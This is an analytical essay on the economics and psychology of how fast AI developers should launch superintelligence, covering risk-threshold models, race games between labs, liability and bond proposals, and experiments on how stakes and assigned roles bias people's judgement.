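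Either faster or slower progress on safety can shorten the wait. If safety work halves the danger every year, waiting 3.9 years is enough. If it reduces the danger by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that it is best to launch at once, despite the 50% risk. A developer who wants to hurry could therefore argue either that safety research is advancing very quickly or that it is making almost no progress.

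Several other assumptions change the wait in the first example, where the danger falls by a tenth each year:

- Someone who cares 3% less about each further year in the future should wait 11.3 years instead of 9.4, because centuries of extra life now count for less.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait for this impatient person drops to 6.7 years and the acceptable risk rises to 25%.
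- If life after the launch is infinitely good, the wait is still 3.6 years, and the acceptable risk is 34%.

The last result matters for the argument about private stakes because an owner's hopes of wealth, power and glory could enter Bostrom's formula in the same way as quality of life. If the danger is above 34%, even an owner who expects infinite rewards should wait, because she would lose them if she died, and the danger will be lower next year. In this model, greed would make her reckless only if she also feared that a rival would claim the rewards first, or believed that the danger was already low.

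Most people would also refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this aversion to risk with a γ of 0.26 applied to years of life, a typical value from studies in health economics. At that value, people would accept at most a 40% chance of death to double their remaining years. This makes the recommended waits longer but doesn't overturn his results. The effect is much smaller than with a γ of 2, because each extra century still adds something worthwhile. By contrast, someone who saw no value in living beyond another 200 years would have a threshold of 80% in the now-or-never model, instead of 97%.

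His more elaborate models separate the periods before and after artificial general intelligence exists. Before it exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the system itself and perhaps use it to speed up their work, so the danger should fall very quickly for some weeks or months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage sooner than we otherwise would and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely.

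In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and a series of tests provides clues. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. Bostrom observes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company with a conflict of interest would find this hard, because the pause would come when the product was ready to sell and its owners had the most to gain from ending the pause early. The first half of the slogan suits those owners, and they might adopt it without the second.

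### Who should be in a hurry

Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence launched sooner than healthy, comfortable people should, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

Age matters a lot to the now-or-never question if the prize is modest, but surprisingly little if it is large. With only 20 years to gain, someone with 15 years left would accept a risk of up to 57% (20 divided by 35), and someone with 60 years left would accept up to 25% (20 divided by 80). With 1,400 years to gain, their thresholds are about 99% and 96%.

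Age also matters when people can wait, even if the prize is 1,400 years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the person with 15 years left should wait two and a half years and accept a 38% risk. The person with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. The prospect of a longer life therefore gives an investor in his seventies a much stronger private reason to hurry than it gives a healthy founder in her forties. A founder with a serious illness would be an exception, and outsiders might never know about the illness.

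People who live comfortably, like people who are young, have more reason to wait. By this reasoning, billionaires should be among the more patient people and the poor among the least. Life expectancy is also shorter in poor countries, and Bostrom finds that their younger populations do not fully make up for this. He concludes that the best launch date is earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many philosophers think it should.

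This argument assumes that the poor would receive the treatments. Critics of the paper have questioned this, and their objection changes the numbers considerably. Suppose that an owner is certain to get 1,400 years from a successful launch, while a villager has only a 1% chance of that and otherwise lives out her 40 years. Her life expectancy after a successful launch is about 54 years, and her threshold is 25%, compared with the owner's 97%. Fair distribution would remove this conflict between them, so an enforceable promise of access to treatment would be worth more than an assurance that the founders mean well.

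How long a self-interested person would wait for superintelligence also depends on what medicine could do without it. If ordinary research gave people another 100 years of life instead of 40, the recommended wait in the same example would rise from about 9 years to 17. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a longer delay, although the effect is limited in his more elaborate models. Some critics complain that he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. Its likelihood also matters to the AI investors who own longevity companies.

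### What the sums leave out

Haggstrom is 58 and writes that he wants to live to 65 without an AI catastrophe killing him. Based on age alone, he should be more impatient than most people, but he finds Bostrom's conclusions abhorrent, mainly because he cares about things the model omits.

The first of these is future generations. If everyone dies in a failed launch, nobody comes after them, whereas people who die of old age leave children and grandchildren behind. Even a small concern for posterity therefore justifies a longer wait. On selfish grounds, the average person should wait 9.4 years and accept a 19% risk. If she were willing to give up a tenth of her life expectancy for later generations, she could wait almost 20 years, until the risk was about 6%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer still, because the danger of waiting would be extinction from some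 other cause, which might be 0.1% a year, rather than a particular person's death, which is 2.5% a year. On that assumption, the wait is about 38 years and the acceptable risk about 1%.

Bostrom has replied to critics online that he would not claim the standpoint of existing people is the right one, all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament" and points out that his earlier papers worked out what follows from caring about all future people. He has also said that the simplest model was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that a risk that high is "acceptable". These replies are fair, but the paper's surgery comparison is far more memorable than its qualifications, and a developer looking for a reason to hurry could easily quote it without them. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, that is,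 advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack.

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the questioner was mad. Some might change their minds after reflection. An advocate of life extension could argue that they do not yet understand what they would be giving up, but that is a reason to persuade them before taking the risk.

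His most serious objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even if the operation is clearly in the patient's interest, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss whether the world's population would have to agree. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of humanity. The objection applies to every model of this kind, because showing that a gamble meets the threshold for benefiting a person doesn't give anyone else the right to take it on that person's behalf, least of all someone who would gain far more from winning.

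### Developers who would die too

A developer who would also die in the catastrophe has a selfish reason to be careful. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how strong that reason is for society as a whole. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

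He then allows that some of the danger may be unavoidable and that much of the money may achieve nothing. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations the best level was zero, because the danger was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

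So if people as a group were selfish but sensible, they would be far more careful than they are. A single developer has less reason to be careful, because she pays for her own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a safety measure would remove a 1% chance of extinction. At $100,000 per person, it is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone. A founder who would pay at most $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of her own death has no selfish reason to spend more than that on the measure, so she will skip it if it costs $2 billion in lost sales. Jones calls the effects on others that a developer leaves out of her own accounts "huge externalities", and concludes that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

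Developers and the public still have different risk thresholds even though they share the danger. The owner who would accept a 90% risk has already taken her own death into account. She accepts more risk than the bystander because she has more to gain.

A self-interested developer would accept more risk if she expected to survive the disaster. The billionaire with a γ of 2 would accept only a 1 in 7,800 chance of death to become ten times richer. But if the disaster would kill many other people and merely halve her own spending, from $40 million a year to $20 million, it would lower her well-being by 0.001 on Jones's scale, while success would raise it by 0.0009. If she cared only about herself, she would then accept a risk of up to 47%.

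## Models of competition: why rivals go faster than they would together

An owner with no competitors can wait for the danger to fall, but if she has a rival, the rival may launch first and take the prize while she waits. Her waiting may then not make the world any safer. In Bostrom's model of a single decider, fear of this was one of the few things that could make a greedy owner reckless. Researchers can use models with several deciders to estimate how much speed this fear adds and when it disappears.

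### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

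A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity is the private stake in this model because it measures what a team loses when someone else does the job equally well.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the trim brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But with n teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

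s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both would be twice as well off with complete safety, since each would still win half the time. Neither can get there alone, because a team that becomes more careful while its rival does not will usually lose.

Five teams in the same position face an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces this to 60%, or eliminates the danger if there are only two teams. The danger also falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then helps little against a more capable team.

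The more the teams know about capability, the higher the chance of disaster. If μ is 2, two hostile teams that know no one's capability will choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead.

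More teams usually mean more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams skimp on safety, and in a large field the winner is rarely weak. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Before trying to reduce the number of competitors, a regulator would need to know that this exception did not apply.

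### The price of a month

The teams in that model choose their precautions once, and the model doesn't include the passage of time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how fast to go through the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab puts a fixed share of its computing power into making its AI more capable, another 5% into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. The AI becomes more dangerous as it improves, but safety knowledge accumulates every month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage.

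A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. In Gan's main case, each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

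Suppose three labs are level, and one considers arriving a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the delay reduces the value of its stake by 0.25%. Its chance of the prize also drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which reduces that value by another 2.5%. To break even, the lab needs its chance of survival to rise by 2.75%.

If all three labs delayed by a month, the chance of survival would rise by some percentage V, which Gan calls the value of a month. A lab that delays alone gets only a third of that, because the other two labs' systems are as dangerous as before. It will therefore accept the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, or V is at least 8.25%. For N labs, with a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a fraction π of the industry's total value, and a contest whose sensitivity to arrival dates is κ (kappa), the general condition is

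V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it has three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25%.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.50%. A lab's speed endangers the other two labs' stakes as well as its own, and it ignores their losses.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5%.

The total is about 8.3% a month, so a lab will refuse to delay unless a month's delay by everyone would raise a 25% chance of survival to about 27%. A rule that bound all the labs would leave their odds of winning the prize unchanged and take into account the danger to all of them. The required proportional increase in the chance of survival would then be 0.25%, one thirty-third as high.

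| Who sets the pace | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
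| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in the third row would nearly ban capability research for almost six years. Labs still finish because their computing power doubles every six months regardless, but a company that could hardly use new chips for research might buy fewer. The version that allows only a year's delay is easier to imagine, and it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

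Gan's formulas also imply that each lab's stake would be worth more than three times as much under the unrestricted common rule as in the race. Entirely selfish labs should therefore want such a rule. But each would gain by breaking it, so a voluntary pledge would not hold in this model.

If one lab slows to the 0.06% share by itself, its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. Gan considers this a poor result because it is only 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves, but it is a large reduction for one lab's decision. However, the lab that slows is worse off. On Gan's formulas, its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1%, and its stake loses about a fifth of its expected value, even though the lab is more likely to survive.

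Spending more on safety helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, racing labs would raise capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For this reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which covers audits but doesn't limit speed. Publishing every finding immediately would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule, since no lab could get ahead. But in practice, publication is late and incomplete, and foreign competitors can read it too.

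### What the contest explains

Gan concludes that the contest for the prize accounts for most of the difference between the race and the common rule, but the share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the 69-point gap. If each lab must first count all the danger its research adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. In that order, the contest accounts for 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

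Neither order is more correct, because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. If a lab ignores two-thirds of the danger, the danger must be three times as large before the lab sees it as outweighing a given gain from speed. Averaging the two orders attributes a 65% share to the contest. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that share falls to 44%, and the contest is no longer the larger cause.

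The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a forecasting group's scenario rather than from measurements, and Gan chose the size of the prize himself. He also had no data on how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds. He assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research and calculated that V would be 8.3% at that speed. Discounting and the hazard externality could explain only 0.75%, so he set κ so that the contest accounted for the rest. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, research would fall to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

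κ therefore also includes anything else that makes labs hurry, such as ambition and misplaced confidence. Misplaced confidence alone could explain the assumed speed. The value of a month is proportional to the total danger, so if racing carried only a 12% chance of catastrophe, V would be about 0.75% at that speed, and no contest would be needed to explain it. Three labs that believed the figure was 12% would thus go just as fast with no prize for coming first, even if the true figure were 75%. If they believed it was 4%, they would choose the same speed even under a common rule.

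The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time, which makes delay useful. Otherwise, going slowly would only prolong the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The common rule maximises the combined value of the labs' own stakes, so it does not represent the public's choice either. It leaves out what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Given the value that Jones puts on a life, those losses would far exceed the worth of any company, so counting them would favour an even slower pace. The rule also leaves out what customers and patients would gain from earlier AI, and counting those gains would favour a faster pace.

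### Does greater danger make rivals careful?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger will not restrain rivals who would both die in a catastrophe. Suppose that launching an AI costs 10 and succeeds with 80% probability, and that each of two rivals loses 1,000 if it fails. The first to launch takes the whole prize if it succeeds, so its expected payoff is 80% of the prize, minus 200 for the risk of disaster, minus 10 for the launch. The rival that held back faces the same risk but gets none of the prize, so its expected payoff is minus 200. Because the risk lowers both payoffs equally, a greater danger does not shrink the first launcher's advantage over its rival.

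The 200 appears on both sides and cancels out. Being first is better than being second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because competitors launch there even though they expect a loss. If the loss from a disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 2,512.5.

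This result depends heavily on what the firm thinks will happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will launch anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The firm's choice then affects only who would cause a disaster, so the size of the disaster doesn't matter. If holding back gave both firms more time for safety work, some of the 200 would no longer cancel out. Tan accepts that restraint may be possible before a race begins and cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players cooperate if the danger exceeds the advantage of going first.

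Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which firms observe and respond to each other. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's.

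When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk from racing is lower than this, both race and earn more than they would by keeping pace. They are therefore not trapped, and any objection has to come from people outside the firms.

If the other firm is certain to race, a firm loses more by slowing down, up to (1 − g)α, because its own growth slows and its rival's does not. When the risk lies between these two limits, a firm will race if it expects its rival to race and pace if it expects its rival to pace. Both firms prefer that both pace, so whether they do depends on whether they trust each other. Above the upper limit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

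With α at 2, β at 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, a leader slows down to let its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, which seems a small loss in exchange for finding out whether the rival would cooperate. The loss would be different with other numbers.

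However, if safety research has already fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise produce restraint. Waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and leave the firm exposed to disaster in the meantime. Greater danger therefore encourages caution only if the firms respond to it early enough.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh considered firms whose internal models become visible only after a delay. When risk is intermediate, firms can sustain pacing if the delay is short, but a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before others can respond. The unreleased models that Mills described at Anthropic and OpenAI make this a real problem. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safer when they knew less about each other, but they chose only once and could not respond to what they learned.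 Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic for companies that compete for years.

The labs in Gan's model, like the earlier teams, choose only once and cannot punish a rival that cheats, which is one reason their race looks so hard to stop. Real companies can monitor each other to some extent, so Gan's 75% figure may overstate the problem even if his other inputs are right.

### Why the bill arrives too late

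The usual legal remedy for an externality is to make whoever caused the harm pay for it. For ordinary harms, the desire to beat a rival, which speeds up Gan's labs, can make firms more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that buy access to one provider's AI, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency that uses it loses money. An agency that reduces such errors lowers its costs and can take business from its rivals, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit.

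The AI's provider may still invest too little in safety, because it does not receive the full benefit of making its AI safer. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises this investment, but a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. He explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, where the market works differently.

If a company worth $1 trillion has a product with a 10% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $5 trillion. But bankruptcy limits the company's loss to the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected payment is only $100 billion, or 2% of the expected damage. A safety measure that cut the damage from $50 trillion to $5 trillion would save the company nothing, because the damage would still exceed its worth. If the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing, because no court, claimant or defendant would be left.

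A penalty for such harms has to come before the disaster. Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian, or issue catastrophe bonds, before they launch. They would forfeit the money if they launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his two-player model, the penalty has to equal the harm to both players combined. He admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some launches.

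Tan also recognises that the prize may be so large that a developer would rather forfeit the deposit than wait. He therefore suggests sharing the prize as well, for example through a treaty that gives the loser a fixed portion. With the numbers used earlier, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize for the firms to wait as long as their joint interest requires. Few winners would agree to that after winning, so the agreement would have to bind the firms in advance.

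### When the most optimistic developer decides

A group of developers might go too far even without greed or rivalry. In 2016 Bostrom and his fellow philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse," in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it.

Suppose that five developers care only about the good of humanity, and all agree that launching a certain AI is right if the danger is below 20%. The true danger is 30%. Each developer estimates it independently, and the estimates are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single developer has a 16% chance of estimating the danger at below 20% and launching by mistake. The chance that at least one developer will do so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

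Overestimating the harm does no damage in this model, because a developer who is too pessimistic stays out while someone else launches. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistaken launch would be only about 1%. They hold no shares in this model, so a rule against holding shares would not reduce the risk.

The example assumes that their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same safety tests, their estimates would rise and fall together. Averaging would then help much less, and the chance of a mistaken launch would move back towards 16%. A selection effect would make things worse, because the estimates would be too low on average.

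A developer's belief that it is safer than its rivals can also drive a race. Suppose one of Tan's two rivals believes its own launch would be 85% safe and the other's 80% safe. By its estimate, going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 50, which is more than the 10 it costs to launch, so it would launch even if the prize were worthless. A worse potential disaster would make it more eager to go first, because the five-point difference in safety would matter more. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their speed in this way, though at most one of the three companies can be safer than both of the others.

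### Telling rivalry, stakes and optimism apart

Rivalry, private stakes and optimism all lead developers to go fast, so an observer cannot tell from their speed alone which is responsible. Amodei and Altman have both publicly supported limits on the whole industry, which suggests they do not think the danger is negligible. But their support does not rule out self-interest, because the labs in Gan's model care only about their own payoffs and would also welcome a rule that bound everyone.

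A better test would be what a developer does when it no longer has to fear a rival, either because it has a long and secure lead or because an enforceable rule holds everyone back. A developer that was hurrying because of rivalry should then slow down sharply, so one that carries on at nearly the same speed has some other reason for hurrying.

A record of what executives believed before they decided would help explain why a developer went ahead. An executive who privately put the danger at 20%, and wrote that he would wait if his competitors did, was responding to rivalry. If he put it at 20% and thought the gamble worthwhile for himself, his private stake is the better explanation. If he put it at 2% while equally informed people without a stake put it at 20%, he was optimistic, but the record alone could not show whether his stake had made him so or he was already optimistic when he took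 the job.

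## Experiments on whether a stake bends judgement

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether a stake changes people's judgement by randomly assigning stakes in experiments with lawsuits, audits, investment advice and jars of coins. These stakes were smaller than a holding of Anthropic's shares, which nobody can hand out at random to see whether they change what people believe about its AI.

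### One accident, two sides

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues built a bargaining game around a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist who collided with a car sued its driver for $100,000. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) describe the 1993 version in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*. The researchers randomly assigned 160 students to act for the plaintiff or the defendant, gave them all the same facts, and asked them what a judge would award. Plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and defendants guessed $24,426. Their estimates of what a neutral outsider would call a fair settlement were even further apart, at $37,028 for plaintiffs and $19,318 for defendants.

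The students earned a small bonus if they guessed the award accurately, so they had a reason to give their honest opinion. The judge had awarded $30,560, so the plaintiffs guessed 27% too high and the defendants 20% too low. Another judge might have chosen a different figure, so that split doesn't show much. Spamann (2020) explains in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that when randomly formed groups make different predictions, at least one group must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. An AI company and its critics could likewise both be wrong about the danger.

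After guessing, each plaintiff negotiated with a defendant for up to 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a deal cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award took effect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later version with 49 pairs. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

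This doesn't prove that biased guesses cause failed talks, because stubborn people might be prone to both. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had addressed this problem by varying when pairs learned their sides. Some pairs learned them before reading the file, while others read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their sides just before negotiating. Everyone had the same facts and incentives by the time the talks began, but 28% of the pairs who had known their sides from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

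*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. A student who knows she is the plaintiff will probably dwell on each sign that the driver was careless. If she formed an impartial view before learning her role, she would have to talk herself out of it, which is harder.

The effect on settlements is less certain than the 1995 experiment suggests. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated that experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often if they knew their sides before reading, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured there being no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. One of their reasons is that participants' tendency to favour their own side's legal arguments fully accounted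 for the drop in settlements. Other experiments provide good evidence that taking a side biases people's judgement, but the evidence that this often changes what they do is weaker.

The same bias affects ideas of fairness. In a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis, which Babcock and colleagues describe, one worker had put in seven hours for $25 and another had put in ten. People who imagined being the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was. Founders who hope to decide how to share the wealth from superhuman AI could have this bias even if they judge the technology's dangers perfectly.

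### Telling a bent belief from a lie

Suppose a financial adviser knows fund A would suit her client better but recommends fund B because it pays her a commission. She could tell this lie just as easily whether she heard about the commission before or after comparing the funds. So if more advisers recommend B when they hear about the commission first, knowing about it must have changed how some of them judged the funds.

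In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked participants to recommend one of two investments to a client, and paid them a commission on only one. Participants recommended that investment more often when they learned of the commission before examining the investments than when they learned of it afterwards.

In an invented example of such a result, 30 out of 100 advisers recommend B if there is no commission, 40 if they hear about the commission late, and 60 if they hear about it early. Hearing late changes the advice of 10 people, who presumably know that they are putting themselves first. Hearing early changes the advice of another 20, who seem to have persuaded themselves that B is better. More than 20 may be deceiving themselves, because some of the 10 may also have found reasons to like B once they knew what it paid.

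Nearly everyone at an AI company learns about their shares long before they see a new model's test results, so they are like the advisers who learn about their incentive early. Some people would choose that position. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), participants chose between conditions that made it easier or harder to distort their own beliefs. About 30% preferred the harder condition, but more than 40% preferred the easier one, even if it cost them money.

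Having to persuade others can also distort a person's beliefs. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave people an intelligence test and told some of them that they could later earn money by convincing others they had done well. These people became more confident about their results, even when they were paid to estimate them accurately in private. Their confidence also made them more persuasive. A founder who spends much of the year trying to persuade investors and recruits has a similar reason to believe what he tells them.

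In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found a weaker version of this effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters' beliefs about the facts moved towards the side they had to argue. An hour of exchanging arguments with opponents did not undo this, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

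### People who make such judgements for a living

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. The researchers asked half of them to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules. They had nothing to gain from this conclusion, whereas in real audits, auditors may depend on a client's fees for years. But they also didn't risk their licences, which auditors can lose for approving bad accounts in a real audit.

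The auditors might have said only what they thought the imaginary client wanted. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this possibility by comparing people's public statements with private judgements that they had clear incentives to make objectively. Association with an interested party influenced both, and the private judgements were consistent with the public ones, so the participants seem to have believed what they said. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them. In this theory, the pressure builds gradually, so no single concession feels like a betrayal of their principles.

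An experiment on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists comes closer to the judgement that AI developers have to make, because it tested judgements of danger. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 experienced experts to assess the same offenders with two well-established scoring systems. They led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores. A standard test of whether an AI model is dangerous could be just as vulnerable to this bias if the people scoring it have to use their judgement.

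Being assigned a side can bias people's judgement even when they aren't paid. Over several years, Spamann randomly assigned 391 law students to act as a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant or a judge in mock arguments about a real insider-trading case. The students then predicted how the Supreme Court would rule. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case and had nothing to gain if their side won.

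Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "self-serving bias", partly because earlier research found that the bias continues after people give up the role, when they no longer have a motive for it. If he is right, a safety team whose job was to argue for release would not become impartial if it lost its shares. A campaigner whose job is to warn about AI would be biased for the same reason, even with no financial interest in being right.

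Lawyers seem to remain overconfident even after years of practice. In a survey that Chao and colleagues describe, 481 American litigators named the minimum result they wanted from a pending case and estimated their chance of getting it. The median estimate was 70%, but only 56% of the lawyers achieved their minimum. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the lawyers were not randomly assigned to clients, and some may have taken cases because they were optimistic about them.

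### Arguing against oneself

Babcock and Loewenstein also warned people about the bias before they negotiated, but the warning changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Spamann had no more success when he reminded some of his students that he now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer".

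Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues had 23 of their 49 pairs do this before making their guesses. The average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the other 26. Only one of the 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26.

The samples were small, and the lists may not explain the whole effect. The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and defendants that judges often award more, which alone could have brought their guesses closer together. Still, the exercise takes very little effort. Before an AI company's executives see a proposed release date, each could write down the best reasons to think the model is unsafe.

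### When disclosure backfires

Most rules on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Doctors tell patients about fees from drug companies, and prospectuses list who owns what. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive it. Participants earned money by accurately guessing the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had studied the jar up close.

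Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know this, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so the average guess rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure therefore helped the conflicted advisers and harmed the guessers it was supposed to protect.

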